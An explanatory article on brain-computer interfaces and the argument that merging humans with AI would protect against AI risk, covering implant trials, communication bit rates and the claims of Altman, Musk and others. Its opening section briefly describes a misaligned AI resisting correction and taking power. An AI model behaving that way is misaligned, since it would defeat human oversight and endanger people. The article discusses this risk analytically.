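# Coupling human brains to AI: protection against AI risk or a new source of it

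## What does coupling a human brain to AI mean, and what can it do today?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) passes signals between a brain and a computer. Some people wear one as a cap or headset, and others have one implanted inside the skull. Nearly everyone with an implant has severe paralysis or has lost clear speech, and uses the device to control a computer or produce a synthetic voice. Over the past decade, some technologists have wanted BCIs to do more. They expect AI to surpass human thinking, and they argue that people will keep a say in what happens only if technology strengthens their minds or connects them directly to AI. Critics reply that an implant would not restrain a hostile AI and could give dangerous power to whoever gets it first.

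One of the two fears driving this debate is of an AI that people cannot control. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and training can produce a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. A misaligned AI much more capable than people might resist correction and take power for itself. At worst, this could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which is why it is called an existential risk.

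The other fear, usually called concentration of power, is that a small group with a powerful enough technology could rule everyone else, even if the technology did exactly what its owners asked. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse, and a group that no longer needed them would face few remaining checks. The two fears can lead to opposite policies, since an implant that helped a few people supervise an AI would also make them more powerful than everyone else.

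### From electrode to command

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode right beside a neuron can detect its individual spikes, while a sensor farther away records only the blurred sum of many cells' activity. Most of the engineering choices follow from this difference. *Motor Cortex Coverage Predicts Signal Strength of a Stentrode Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface* explains that electrodes on the scalp need no surgery but have limited resolution and take a long time to set up. Electrodes placed on the brain's surface or in its tissue record in much finer detail, but implanting them requires opening the skull, and those in the tissue tend to lose signal quality over time. The Stentrode, made by the company Synchron, is a compromise. A doctor threads it through the jugular vein into a blood vessel near the motor cortex, the region that controls movement,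 and it records through the vessel wall.

The raw signal then goes to a decoder, a program that has learned which patterns of brain activity go with which intentions. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay hosted by MIT, describes a speech system whose implant records on 192 channels. Software counts the spikes on each channel in 50-millisecond slices, and a neural network turns the counts into probabilities for phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. A language model then picks the most likely sentence. So in a modest sense the best BCIs already couple a brain to AI, because AI does the decoding.

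The decoder in such a system intercepts a command that the motor cortex is sending towards muscles that no longer respond, which the essay compares to mending a broken wire. This is narrower than picking up "thoughts", since private reflection mostly involves other brain regions. That boundary may not hold, though. Paradromics, a Texas company, reported in September 2026 that its first implant recipient showed distinct patterns both when she tried to speak and when she only imagined speaking.

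All of this is read access, the recording of brain activity. Write access, which means changing brain activity by stimulation, is harder. Reading needs only a loose statistical match between brain activity and words. Researchers ask a person to attempt a known word many times, fit the decoder to the results, and rely on the person to notice and correct mistakes. Writing has to be more precise, because a natural perception depends on a particular pattern across a large population of cells, and current from an electrode excites many of the neurons within reach at once. For touch, researchers have a map of which patch of cortex corresponds to each patch of skin, so a crude pulse in the right place feels like a touch on a particular finger. Nobody has a comparable map for a belief or for a step in an argument.

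The longest human record of this kind of stimulation comes from a study of touch, summarised in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026). The study followed five people for between two and ten years and delivered more than 170 million pulses into their brain tissue. Stimulation still produced sensations of touch in the participant followed for ten years, though the current needed for a person to feel anything rose by an average of 3.67 microamperes a year. On 53 occasions a sensation outlasted the pulse that caused it, once for about nine and a half minutes, but none of these episodes hurt or needed treatment. The researchers worked in supervised sessions with preset limits, and Xing and colleagues caution that the results do not establish a safe dose for continuous use or for other parts of the brain.

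Doctors also use a blunter form of write access called deep brain stimulation, which sends current into structures far below the brain's surface to calm the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and some other disorders. Newer versions also read brain activity. They track a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that accompanies the symptoms, and adjust the current as the rhythm rises and falls. Deep brain stimulation can change how a person moves, and sometimes their mood, without putting specific content into the mind. In June 2026 the German company CorTec described a stroke patient who used a single implant both for stimulation to aid his recovery and to control a computer. CorTec's chief executive said in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the company knew of no earlier case.

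### Four proposals that people often run together

The most modest proposal is augmentation, which means using technology to raise a healthy person's mental abilities above their usual level. An interface might improve memory or attention, or let someone consult software without typing. The person still does the thinking, with the device as a tool. The investment researchers at Contrary Research report that Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk founded in 2016, plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once its medical trials consistently show that the implants are safe.

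Merging goes further, joining a person to an AI so closely that the two are meant to work as one mind. Some of its backers see this as humanity's best protection against AI risk. It would require reading much more from the brain than movement commands and sending back signals rich enough to carry ideas, though augmentation could succeed without either.

In a third role, interfaces would leave people's abilities unchanged but might help with alignment research, the work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Developers now teach AI systems what people want largely through text and human ratings of the systems' answers. Brain recordings might add information that ratings don't capture, such as reactions people never report. The interface would only need to read brain activity, and a limited group of volunteers could supply the data. It is unclear whether the recordings would reveal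 more about human values than careful questions do.

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) means making people much more intelligent by any method, with or without a link to AI. A very good implant would count, but many advocates have biological methods in mind, such as choosing among embryos by genetic variants associated with intelligence. Someone born that way would have no hardware in their head, so worries about hacked implants or an AI steering its user would not apply. Other worries would, including the wait of about two decades for the child to grow up. Evidence for one of these proposals is often of little use in judging another. For example, a man moving a cursor with his motor cortex shows that read access works, but that result has no bearing on embryo selection.

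### What people with implants do now

That man, in most accounts, is Noland Arbaugh, whose story Vance tells in *The Merge*. An accident at a lake in 2016, just after he finished college, left Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down. For eight years he operated a screen with a stick in his mouth. On 28 January 2024, in Phoenix, he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A surgeon removed a disc of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The device is about the size of a quarter and sends signals wirelessly. That spring, Neuralink disclosed that some of the threads had pulled out of the tissue and that it had compensated for the lost electrodes by changing the decoding software.

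Arbaugh has used the implant to play video games and study Japanese, according to The Debrief, and Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page quotes him as saying he found work through it. The device sends his intended movements to a computer, and the computer's output reaches him through his eyes and ears, as it does for everyone else. Vance overstates what the device does by presenting Arbaugh as an early case of the Merge, a person with AI "fused right into his brain".

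It is surprisingly hard to count the people who have had brain–computer interface implants. One review that Xing and colleagues cite found 67 people with implants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review from 2025, identified 80. In October 2026 the founder of a rival company put the total at "around one hundred", in a letter quoted in Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026). That now looks too low, because speakers at a forum in Shanghai reported that about 120 people in China alone had lived with an implant for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum*. Adding Neuralink's more than 30 participants, Synchron's ten and the older university trials brings the world total to roughly two hundred, though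 there is much room for disagreement about which devices count.

China is also the only country where doctors can prescribe one. Its regulator approved NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, on 13 March 2026. The first commercial operation followed on 13 July, and by 5 December surgeons had done 14. NEO's electrodes rest outside the membrane that covers the brain (Liu, 2026, *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*), and the system drives a powered glove for people with spinal injuries in the neck. Its first paying recipient told Yicai that he can now pick things up and pour water, but would like a lighter glove and finer finger control. The president of the hospital that operated on him said that a year after surgery, 81.3 percent of trial participants had markedly better use of their arms even without the glove. Yicai mentions no comparison group, so ordinary rehabilitation may explain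 part of that gain.

Neuralink's brain implant is still in trials. On 25 November 2026, the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a paralysing disease. Companies rely on pivotal trials when they seek permission to sell a product. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* stresses that this clearance is not approval of the implant itself. Neuralink is also running a speech trial and lists a trial to restore some vision as upcoming.

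On 12 November, Synchron stopped enrolling patients in the trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the lead that connects the electrodes to the implanted electronics, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). The company said that it had found no safety hazard and that the FDA had not ordered the pause. One of the ten people with the earlier version has used it for more than five years.

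The number of electrodes varies widely between these devices. The first Stentrode has 16, and the array in the long-running BrainGate trials has 96, according to the clinical review *Brain-computer interface*. Arbaugh's implant has 1,024. Even good software cannot recover signals that the electrodes don't pick up. More electrodes generally provide more information, but their position also matters. Synchron recipients whose device lay along more of the motor cortex had stronger signals.

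Progress has been most striking in speech. Paradromics operated on its first participant, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, in June 2026. By September she was choosing her own words, and she talked with her grandchildren on a live phone call. This is the company's account of one person, who still has some speech. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in the Netherlands who used an implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, she had no other way to start a conversation. Her control eventually became unreliable, though nobody found a technical fault, and she stopped using the implant.

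Synchron has come closest to coupling a brain to a chatbot, although the chatbot's text still appears on a screen. Since 2024 it has used OpenAI's models to suggest replies to messages, so that a user who can make only a few selections can pick a whole sentence instead of spelling one out.

### Worn devices, and healthy people

Far more people use devices that need no surgery, including at least several hundred thousand patients in China, according to Yicai. These devices pick up much less brain activity than implants do. They are typically used to detect that someone is trying to move or imagining a movement, and to trigger a machine that helps. Liu describes a robotic hand for stroke patients that works this way and is still in development.

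Much richer decoding is possible without surgery, but so far only with equipment nobody could wear. Researchers have used fMRI, a hospital scan that tracks blood flow in the brain, to reconstruct continuous language that people were hearing or imagining. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that participants could spoil the decoding by deliberately thinking about something else. Several companies now hope to use ultrasound to get better signals from a wearable device. One of them, Bridge Neurotech, began enrolling healthy adults for its first human study in October 2026, but the volunteers only do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity.

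No brain interface has yet raised a healthy person's general reasoning ability. The implant trials were unlikely to show such an effect, since they enrol people with serious disabilities and mostly measure how well the decoder works. Of the 112 studies in the 2025 systematic review, only 17.9 percent assessed clinical outcomes. Restoring a lost function also does not imply that the same device could raise an intact one above normal. For example, Arbaugh's implant lets him play chess, but there is no sign that it helps him choose better moves.

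Surgery is another obstacle. Between 2004 and 2021, BrainGate's investigators followed 14 people with implants and recorded 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. About half were skin problems, mostly around the connector that passed through the scalp, and no infection inside the skull required hospital treatment or removal of the implant. A person who cannot speak may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person who already has AI on a phone would need a much larger benefit than any trial has yet shown.

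## Why do some people think merging with AI would protect humanity?

The best-known backers of merging with AI see it as a way for humanity to survive. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who co-founded it with him before starting Neuralink, both argued in 2017 that people would be safer joined to advanced AI than living alongside it. Their case contains three arguments, which are usually mixed together. The first is that merging would prevent a fight between people and AI. The second is that people will be left behind unless they can communicate with machines much faster. The third is that joining billions of people to AI would prevent a few people from holding its power. Each argument depends on different premises, so a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

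### The rivalry argument

Altman made the argument from rivalry in a short essay, Altman's *The Merge* (2017), which shares its title with Vance's later article. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI that is more intelligent than they are.
2. People and that AI would be like two species that both want to be dominant.
3. Only one of them can be dominant.
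4. Two species that want something only one can have will come into conflict.
5. If people and AI became one team whose members cared about each other, they would have nothing to fight over.
6. So a merge is probably the best outcome available.

Altman gives real support only to premise 1. He writes that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them, and that computing hardware and the number of people working on AI were growing exponentially. He also thinks it is arrogant to assume people will never build anything smarter than themselves.

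The essay takes premise 2 for granted. An AI could be far more capable than people without wanting to rule them, and the essay doesn't explain where such a desire would come from. Musk came closer to offering evidence in a 2018 interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. He said that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small corners of the world, and that people could end up the same way.

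However, the comparison supports a slightly different claim from Altman's. People harmed gorillas because they wanted the land gorillas lived on, not because they set out to dominate them. The blogger Tim Urban, who interviewed Musk for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), makes the same point about the many species that people harm without ill will. If he is right, the argument doesn't need an AI that seeks dominance, only one with large projects and little reason to leave room for anyone else. But then merging would have to change the AI's projects, which is harder than settling who is in charge.

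Premise 5 depends on what counts as a merge, and Altman leaves this very open. He writes that people might plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the process had already begun with phones, search engines and social media feeds. But in his own example, people and software had grown closer without becoming a team, since he complained that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do.

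Altman saw the main alternative to a successful merge as humanity being the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fading away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.

### The speed argument

Musk's worry begins with thumbs. A person can take in a screenful of information quickly, but has to speak or type to send anything back, and he told Urban that output had got worse as people moved from ten-finger keyboards to phones. Language also loses detail. A speaker squeezes a rich idea into a few words, and the listener has to guess at the rest. From there his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

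1. AI will become much more intelligent than people.
2. By a computer's standards, people send information extremely slowly.
3. If the connection is too slow, the AI will act without people, because they are not worth waiting for.
4. The more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them.
5. A direct brain interface could make the connection faster by many orders of magnitude, enough for a person and an AI to work as one.
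6. So such an interface would make people less likely to be left behind or attacked.

For premise 1, Musk pointed to AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five and was soon winning every game against top players. He argues most often for premise 2. In 2024 he said that people communicate at a few bits per second while AI can communicate at terabits per second, and that AI would get bored waiting for them. "It's like talking to a tree," he said (Fortune, 2024). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he guesses that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in five years, which would be an enormous advance but still only a millionth of a terabit per second.

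The argument depends most on premises 3 and 4, but they get much less support than the others. Instead of arguing for premise 4, Musk asked Urban how anyone could ensure that AIs' aims don't conflict with humanity's interests if AIs are separate from people and vastly more intelligent. That is a good question, but it gives no reason to think that a faster connection would change an AI's aims.

Musk tries to supply that reason by describing AI as a third layer of the mind. He divides the brain into the limbic system, which he associates with drives and emotions, and the cortex, which reasons and plans. AI would be a "digital tertiary layer" on top of these. He thinks people already have a primitive version in their phones and computers, and that losing a phone feels a little like losing a limb. On this view, people are already cyborgs, and an implant would only improve a connection that now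 runs through their fingers.

The image is also meant to show that a more intelligent part can join a mind without turning against it. The cortex is much better at reasoning than the limbic system, yet the two mostly work well together. Someone with an empty stomach says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Urban explains that, similarly, a person whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like indecision.

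Musk assumes that this analogy carries over to AI. The cortex and the limbic system share one body and die together, whereas the AI in his plan would be a customised system running in the cloud, with only the interface inside the head. A person could also feel that the AI's answers were their own while the AI was in charge. Urban, who is very sympathetic, admits that he could never hold on to the idea for long. One night it made sense to him that the AI would simply be him, but by the next day it seemed like something he would be communicating with.

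Urban raised another doubt with Musk, that even with a perfect connection, people would still think far more slowly than computers. Musk conceded that the interface would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in a different direction. So he assumes that communication is the bottleneck worth fixing, even if human thought remains slow.

He also thought the merged interface had to arrive before digital superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had advanced too far. He therefore rejected genetic methods of making people more intelligent as too slow.

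Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes a gentler version of the argument that doesn't assume AI will be hostile. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, he expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then of a hundred people and then a thousand. These systems would work for their owners, but nobody would understand in detail how they interacted. Ball writes that augmentation is "likely the only way" to keep up with the rapid invention and complexity that would result. He focuses on devices that don't require surgery, and acknowledges that a breakthrough in ordinary software design might be enough.

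Ball is more candid than Musk about whether these technologies would let people keep pace with AI. He says nobody has any idea, but humans may lose their primacy if they don't try. He also sees a problem if merging works, because people who merged would probably outcompete those who refused, "perhaps comically so". He doubts that markets alone would leave anyone free to opt out, and thinks governments would eventually have to protect people who did.

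### The dispersal argument

When Urban asked what might go wrong with superintelligence, Musk named two possibilities. The AI might go rogue, or a small group of people might monopolise it. Merging is supposed to help with both, and the argument about monopoly has its own premises:

1. Whoever controls superintelligent AI will have immense power over everyone else.
2. Nobody can safely trust one person, company or government with that much power.
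3. If everyone who wanted one could have an AI extension of their own mind, billions of people would each hold a share of the power.
4. People with roughly equal shares would keep one another in check.
5. So making the merge available to everyone would protect humanity from a tyrant, and would tie AI to what large numbers of people want.

Musk argues for premise 2 from political experience. He told Urban that a wise philosopher king would be fine, but most dictators turn out to be horrible, which is why people put up with democracy. For premise 4, he argued that if everyone came from Superman's home planet, nobody would have an advantage, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster. In 2018, he told Axios that the goal was a "democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it "in a purely digital form".

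Musk assumes premise 3. He imagined "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" deciding the future together, but that would require billions of people to get the interface at about the same time. A single early Superman is the danger he describes. Urban expects the first users to be rich and points to mobile phones as a precedent. A 1983 model cost almost $9,000 in 2017 money, and by 2017 more than half of all people owned a phone. Whether brain interfaces would spread the same way, and whether early owners would let them, is a separate dispute. Musk also assumes that each person would control the AI at the other end of the link, although a company would presumably be running it.

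Giving billions of people powerful AI of their own doesn't obviously require a brain interface, since they could have it on their phones. Altman now seems to think along these lines. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he proposes solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any one person, company or country hold too much of it. Neither safety nor wide access depends on merging in this plan. The essay mentions brain interfaces as something the 2030s may bring, and he expects at least some people to "plug in" while many others carry on much as before.

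Musk's case for spreading AI's power among many people requires a brain link only if someone using an AI on a phone would be too slow to direct it, and so would not really hold that power. His case also fits awkwardly with Altman's 2017 hope for one team in which everyone cares about everyone else, because Musk relies on many Supermen with different aims being able to stop each other. Both may be possible if people and AI are on good terms while human groups compete, but joining each person to an AI could equally turn human quarrels into quarrels between much more powerful human-AI pairs.

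Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, approaches merging with a similar distrust of central power. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* advocates "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. When Buterin discussed the essay on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host noted that both the investor Marc Andreessen and an account devoted to AI-risk memes had praised it.

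In a section titled "A happy path: merge with the AIs?", Buterin argues that someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government becomes strong enough to stop every small group from trying. He thinks people working with their hands and a screen could not compete with it, so he wants much closer cooperation between people and computers, starting with brain interfaces. This is mostly the speed argument again, but it also involves concentrated power, because he believes that preventing superintelligence would require a very powerful authority. Buterin mostly asserts that such an authority would be needed, and a treaty among the few countries able to make advanced chips might be an alternative.

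### Who is building towards a merge now

Efforts to merge humans with AI have much more funding now than when Altman and Musk first made these arguments. The people raising that money talk more about convenience and creativity than about survival.

The largest new venture is Merge Labs, which came out of semi-secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million in funding. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines* lists OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video-game executive Gabe Newell among its backers. TechInformed cites press reports that the deal valued the company at about $850 million. Three of the six founders are researchers: Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who had built ultrasound brain interfaces at the non-profit Forest Neurotech. The others are Sam Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, who know each other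 from World, a project to verify people's identities.

Merge Labs wants to reach far more of the brain than electrodes can, without pushing anything into its tissue. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain and, according to Norman, still pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. The company hopes to make neural activity easier to detect with ultrasound by putting proteins into neurons. It has not said how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory presumes a gene therapy, and notes that no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years. The first users would be patients, but the founders want a product that they and as many other people as possible could use.

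Merge Labs' stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment by saying that brain interfaces will give people a natural way to interact with AI. Neither presents merging as protection from a hostile system. Blania does link the company to the approach of AI as capable as people, and told Core Memory that a device like this is "equally important". But his reason is that it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience.

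Altman runs OpenAI, which builds the kind of AI that merging is meant to protect against, and co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to sell the technology for merging. OpenAI describes his role at Merge Labs as "in a personal capacity". The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that he would not invest in it himself, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He could still gain influence or reputation from its success, and OpenAI, as an investor, has a direct financial interest. Musk also has interests in both technologies, through Neuralink and the AI business at SpaceX. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to examine closely the premises the two men don't defend.

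In September 2026, Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google researcher who has long predicted that technology will let people transcend their biological brains, became an adviser to Subsense. The California company hopes to get tiny particles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Subsense has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice and had only a non-working model of the cap to show. Kurzweil's reason overlaps with Musk's premise about slow output, since he thinks phones slow down people's access to AI. But he spoke of reaching "greater frontiers" and did not mention a threat.

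Naomi Bashkansky's *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) gives the most detailed recent picture of merging with AI. Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI on 23 July 2026 and joined Conduit the next day as a founding researcher. Conduit is training models to turn brain activity into text using sensors outside the skull. She describes three future scenes that she considers "optimistic but highly plausible".

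In 2027, she puts on a headband and looks over a chart made by an AI agent. The software turns her vague confusion about the labels into a written request to fix them, and it sends another batch of instructions every ten seconds. By 2030, AI companies train their models to accept Conduit's encoded brain signals directly, so she can convey a mental image without words. Conduit has also started work on implants and write access. By 2035, the AI feels like a sixth sense and another limb, and write access has made her think faster even when the AI is off.

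The link to Musk is explicit. In her heading for 2035, AI is no longer "other", the word he used with Urban, and one of Conduit's founders went into the field because of that interview. But her argument differs from his. She imagines that without the headband, using AI in 2030 would be like talking to a powerful alien that wants to help but isn't sure what she wants. Better access to her thoughts would clear up the misunderstanding. This assumes that the AI is already trying to serve her, which is what people worried about misaligned AI doubt.

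Her evidence for the forecasts is that each tenfold increase in Conduit's hours of recordings has raised, by about the same amount, a score for how closely its predictions match the meaning of what people wrote. That is encouraging for the company, but it doesn't show when the text will be good enough to act on. The recordings pair brain activity with what people were writing, whereas her 2027 scene needs the software to work out requests that nobody has put into words. She works for the company that would sell the headband, and she sets the first scene only a year after joining it.

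Musk still argues that merging with AI would protect humanity, though less consistently than before. In June 2025, as Neuralink laid out plans for thousands and eventually millions of implants, he compared its hardware's effect on the brain to upgrading from a 56-kilobit modem to broadband (Tesla North, *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update*, 2025). Olson reports that he wanted to increase production in 2026 so that humans could keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go awry (*Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, 2026). She also reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to delay having children until such implants can augment their intelligence.

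Musk's schedule for giving healthy people brain implants has slipped. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities could be using the technology in eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. A 2026 IBTimes UK headline, *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology,' Says Healthy People Could Get Brain Chips by 2030*, gives a later date. His forecast for AI leaves little time after that. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and doubted that humans would still be in control in ten. According to a forum user's summary of the interview, *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), the safeguard he proposed was for competing AI companies to review one another's models before release.

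By October Musk had also changed his mind about humanity being a biological bootloader for machine intelligence. He had long used the word "bootloader" as a warning, much as Altman did in 2017. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reports that he now suggested humanity might succeed by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. He still voiced concern about AI safety, but he could now count the outcome that merging was supposed to prevent as a success.

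## Could a faster brain connection let people keep pace with AI?

Musk's speed argument assumes that people fall behind AI because they send information too slowly. A direct brain link would fix this only if people had much more to send than they can say or type, and if the gain were large enough to matter against AI that keeps improving. Decades of research measuring human communication provide decent evidence on the first condition, and the second is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

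### How fast people and implants communicate

Engineers measure information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits settle a choice among about a thousand. Written English carries less information than its alphabet suggests, because readers can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per character. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) use his figure to calculate an advanced typist's rate. At 120 words per minute and five characters per word, the typist produces ten characters, or about ten bits, a second.

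By the same conversion, typing on a phone at 36 words per minute is 3 bits per second, and conversation at 160 words per minute is about 13. Other researchers get a higher figure for speech. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives the rate as about 39 bits per second if researchers count the information in the sounds, but about 13 if they count the information in the words.

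The fastest communication implants decode speech. In two 2023 studies, people who had lost clear speech tried to say sentences while electrodes recorded from the part of the motor cortex that controls the face and mouth. One system produced 62 words per minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The other reached 78 words per minute, but from a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* calls that speed a record. Both systems got roughly one word in four wrong, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review.

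| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes attempted handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 |
| Speech implant, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 5 |
| Speech implant, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

The last column uses one bit per character throughout and deducts nothing for errors, so it flatters the implants.

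Accuracy has since improved greatly. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a 45-year-old man with ALS who has four 64-electrode arrays in his speech motor cortex. One decoder continuously turns his attempted speech into text, and two others let him move a cursor and click by imagining hand movements. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the man used the system for two years without researchers present and works full time.

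In November 2026, a team in Shanghai announced results for a woman with ALS who speaks Mandarin, a language in which the pitch of a syllable changes its meaning. She has a second implant to pick up the tones. After she had trained with the system for over a month, it could turn what she tried to say into text at roughly 80 characters a minute with more than 95 percent accuracy, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). When she formed the words silently, the speed rose to about 110 characters a minute, with accuracy above 90 percent. Fluent Mandarin speakers usually speak at well over 200.

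Results for pointing are similar. Neuralink said in May 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second with a cursor, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. Devices that need no surgery do far worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports a test in which people selected targets of varying difficulty with both a mouse and a headband. The mouse averaged between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second, and the headband never averaged more than half a bit per second.

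Musk has a point that typing with thumbs is slow. Someone typing on a phone sends information at about a quarter of the rate of someone talking. But a microphone closes that gap without surgery, and none of these speech implants is as fast as an ordinary voice.

### Where the figure of ten bits per second comes from

People might still think faster than they can speak. If so, they should be much faster at tasks that need little or no movement, and Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that would show this.

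In one example, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a world-record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube, which means taking in about 11.8 bits per second, close to the typist's rate.

Memory contests give similar numbers. A record holder who memorised the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in almost 18 bits per second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. Zheng and Meister also estimate 10 for a professional player of the video game StarCraft and 7 for a top Tetris player. Estimates are higher for a few activities, including reading (28 to 45) and recognising objects (30 to 50). "Ten bits" is therefore a round number for a range of about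 5 to 50.

The senses take in far more. The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. The brain discards nearly all of this before it reaches a decision, and nobody knows why. Part of the reason seems to be that people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering many at once would give them an enormous advantage. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts the capacity of the brain's high-level control process lower still, at 3 to 4 bits per second.

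A faster connection couldn't overcome a limit inside the brain, because a chain of steps can run no faster than its slowest step. Suppose a person forms choices at ten bits per second. If paralysis leaves them able to send only one or two, a better interface could make them several times faster. But a healthy person can already send choices about as fast as they form them, so most of a better interface's capacity would go unused. Even if the person sent 40 bits per second, more than 99.99 percent of the capacity of the megabit-per-second link Musk hopes for would be unused.

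Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people think far more than they can communicate. A person could choose any of about a thousand thoughts or actions in the next second, which makes it feel as though they could carry out all of them at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about ten bits per second and could just as well use a telephone.

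### Replies to the ten-bit result

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply accepting the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. The two think movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes Sauerbrei calling the findings on conscious tasks "airtight".

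Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. A fast link might therefore help someone control a robot body skilfully. It would help much less with directing an AI's research or checking its plans, because that work is deliberate.

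Angle has a commercial interest in high data rates, which makes his concessions more credible. He accepts that people act on only tens of bits per second, and says that implants already carry enough data for a person to exchange messages at typical typing and texting speeds. He argues for faster devices because of the experiences they could provide. Someone who has lost their sight wants to see again, and a spoken description of the room is no substitute. He adds that a device may need to record far more than it sends on, just as a speed camera needs a detailed image to read the few characters on a number plate. This is a good reason to build implants with more electrodes, but it doesn't mean that their users will think faster.

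Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that every existing measurement comes from people using their natural bodies, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that no experiment has measured. Jiang doubts that such a stream would be orders of magnitude faster. Brain rhythms have kept similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume, perhaps because every brain has to match the timing of muscles. A person also has to form an intention, choose it over the alternatives and confirm it before it counts as something they meant, and more electrodes would not obviously speed up any of those steps.

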